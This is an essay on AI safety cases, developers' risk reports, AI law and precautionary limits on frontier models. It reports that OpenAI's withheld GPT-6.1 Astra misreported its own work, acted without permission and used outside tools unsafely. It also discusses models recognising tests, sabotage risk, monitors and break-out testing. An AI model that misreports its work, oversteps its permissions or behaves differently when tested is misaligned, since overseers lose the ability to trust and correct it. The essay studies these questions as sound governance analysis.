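A developer that wants others to accept its decision has to explain why the residual risk is tolerable. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In 2024, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible", but thought a safety case should still be clear and checkable. Ideally, it would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

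The purchasing company's safety case might claim that no fault in the agent will cost more than $300,000 before the end of June. An auditor has verified that the gateway contained the $150,000 cap on 4 January, and that employees found all 30 faults planted in a test within two days. The claim also depends on predictions that nobody will remove the cap, that real faults will be as easy to notice as planted ones, and that someone will be on duty over Easter. If the company writes these predictions down, readers can challenge each one and are less likely to mistake the two verified facts for proof.

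Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, apply this to tests for dangerous abilities. Testers usually give a model a simpler substitute for the dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network. Failure on the substitute is reassuring only if a model that could do the dangerous task could also do the substitute. Testers must also have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, and have brought out its full ability.

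Claims about future models need more assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for a "precursor", an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and to stop when they see it. This works only if the dangerous ability depends on the precursor and appears long enough after it in training for a test to fall in between. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of that gap, or even whether there is one. They list seven assumptions about future models. If each had a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be about 70 percent.

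Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review them. Development of high-risk systems should stop if the assumptions don't hold "with very high probability". This rule is demanding because they also argue that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions. A regulator who agreed with them would have to halt much of frontier AI development. Even a regulator who disagreed could require developers to list their assumptions, which would be useful without the power to stop development.

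The kind of argument a developer needs also changes as its models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers of current systems to argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, they would have to argue that safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause one. OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. For hacking, OpenAI can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, so its case has to rest on safeguards and on the model's conduct, which are harder to establish.

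### Safety cases at OpenAI and risk reports at Anthropic

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

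The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several measures in the proposed guidelines. Developers would review training data for tasks that reward cheating, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and limit how often a model may recognise a test before training must stop. A live monitor would alert staff and pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

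The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve a run. Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants any attempt at misconduct to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He worries most that a safety case made from a list of known risks omits the unknown ones. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but not enough for sufficiently advanced AI.

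OpenAI had put part of this into effect by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also try to break out of the test environment to find its weaknesses. The company relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. The risk that remains when these layers work together is still hard to calculate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers and researchers have only begun to explore methods for estimating residual risk from tests of safeguards.

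The reports from the four outside assessors should show more about how good OpenAI's safety cases are. OpenAI describes the assessors' work as complementing those cases, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess. Until the reports appear, outsiders have mostly OpenAI's own descriptions.

Anthropic publishes its assessments in Risk Reports, which became a central part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of its models sabotaging human efforts to be very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion. The wording acknowledges that some risk remains, but "very low" gives readers no number to compare with a risk tolerance.

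The February revision also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The risk from Anthropic's own model is the same whether a competitor is six months behind or level with it, so people outside the company may have to bear more risk when competitors are close. Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company.

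### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published its guidelines, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

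The model had improved in another way, giving up less easily on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a choice between persistence and staying within limits. A purchasing agent that keeps trying is useful when a supplier's website is down, but harmful when the obstacle is a missing approval.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a model whose risks it had already accepted, found Astra worse in two important respects, and decided that the benefits didn't justify the difference. It did not need to prove that Astra would cause harm. Such a decision can be reasonable even if the tests are imperfect, because a delay is easier to reverse than a harmful release. The company plans to train the same base model further.

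The decision shows less about what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a risky one. A harder case would be a model that customers like but that mainly endangers other people. Holding back a release also does not reduce the risks of training and internal use. The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September was a different model, and OpenAI had not released it either.

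### What the law requires

Current laws contain four kinds of duty, and none of them guarantees a safe outcome.

| Duty | Main provisions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Records of the past** | EU AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems must log events automatically | Whether the logs are true and complete |
| **Assessment of future risk** | EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice; published safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Whether the assessment is right, and often how much risk is acceptable |
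| **Monitoring and incident reports** | EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73: a monitoring plan, and reports normally within 15 days; SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; RAISE Act: 72 hours | Incidents that nobody notices |
| **Audits** | The EU code calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases; SB 53 requires developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played | What the evaluators had no access to |

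The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that pays for office chairs. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported. Articles 72 and 73 concern the same high-risk systems, so in practice they are delayed too. The Act requires providers of these systems to judge the residual risk "acceptable", but it gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

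Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires their developers to test the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Its signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release.

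California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must then follow their frameworks, and a court could penalise them for failing to, but weaker rules would be easier to keep. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European duties. It applies to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases.

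The reporting period for an incident generally starts when the developer learns of it. Even if a law had covered the June access to the Medicare portal, a 15-day period might not have started until August. A regulator can check whether a report arrived on time, but the harm may depend more on how long the developer took to notice the incident.

The United States may eventually have a single national system of AI rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules since September and supports state laws in the meantime, as Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI's earlier blueprint, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, recommended a federal framework similar to Illinois' SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks. CAISI, a government body, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but could only recommend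 safeguards, not block a release. Supporters of this limit want to avoid a licensing system. The blueprint leaves unclear what should happen if CAISI finds a model too dangerous to release.

### Is it too late once the model exists?

Many of these measures start with a finished model. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this approach suits cars better than advanced AI. A faulty brake is harmless to the public until the car is on the road, but an AI system can do damage while its developers are still building and testing it. Their tests may also mislead them. Korzekwa cites a simulation in which a researcher tested digital organisms in a separate environment and eliminated those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, but they kept reproducing outside it.

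The incidents of 2026 support the first part of this objection, because they happened during training or testing, when a review before release would have come too late. But none was a catastrophe, and they don't show how likely one is. Korzekwa also accepts that rules modelled on product safety could be useful alongside other rules.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of the objection by moving the check into training. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches before he resigned, thinks a deeper change is necessary. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argues that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents can act autonomously, and that AI companies need redundant safeguards like those in nuclear plants.

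The case for going beyond ordinary risk management to a precautionary limit is strongest for harms that nobody could reverse. Insurance and compensation are useless if too few people survive to collect them, and monitoring helps only if someone can still intervene. A precautionary limit would stop developers from building a more capable system until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. It would differ from ordinary risk management mainly when the evidence is unclear. Without the limit, a company may go ahead because nobody has shown that the system is dangerous, but with it the company would have to wait.

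OpenAI proposed such limits for the whole industry on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, then over N tokens

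perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. The Greek site InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. A limit on computing power would be easier to check by accounting for chip-hours, but computing power is a cruder measure of what a model can do.

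Critics of precautionary limits can also point out that a careful developer falls behind others. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its pause in September as a reason for common standards, which would also bind its rivals. But its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. If a state or company refused to join, the others would have to decide whether to keep waiting.

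Limits can also hinder safety research. OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model only by letting staff use it, so a ban on building that model would have prevented the company from learning about them. This is a good argument for cautious use when failures are small and easy to notice, but it is much weaker when a system's first serious failure could be irreversible, because developers would have no chance to apply what they learned.
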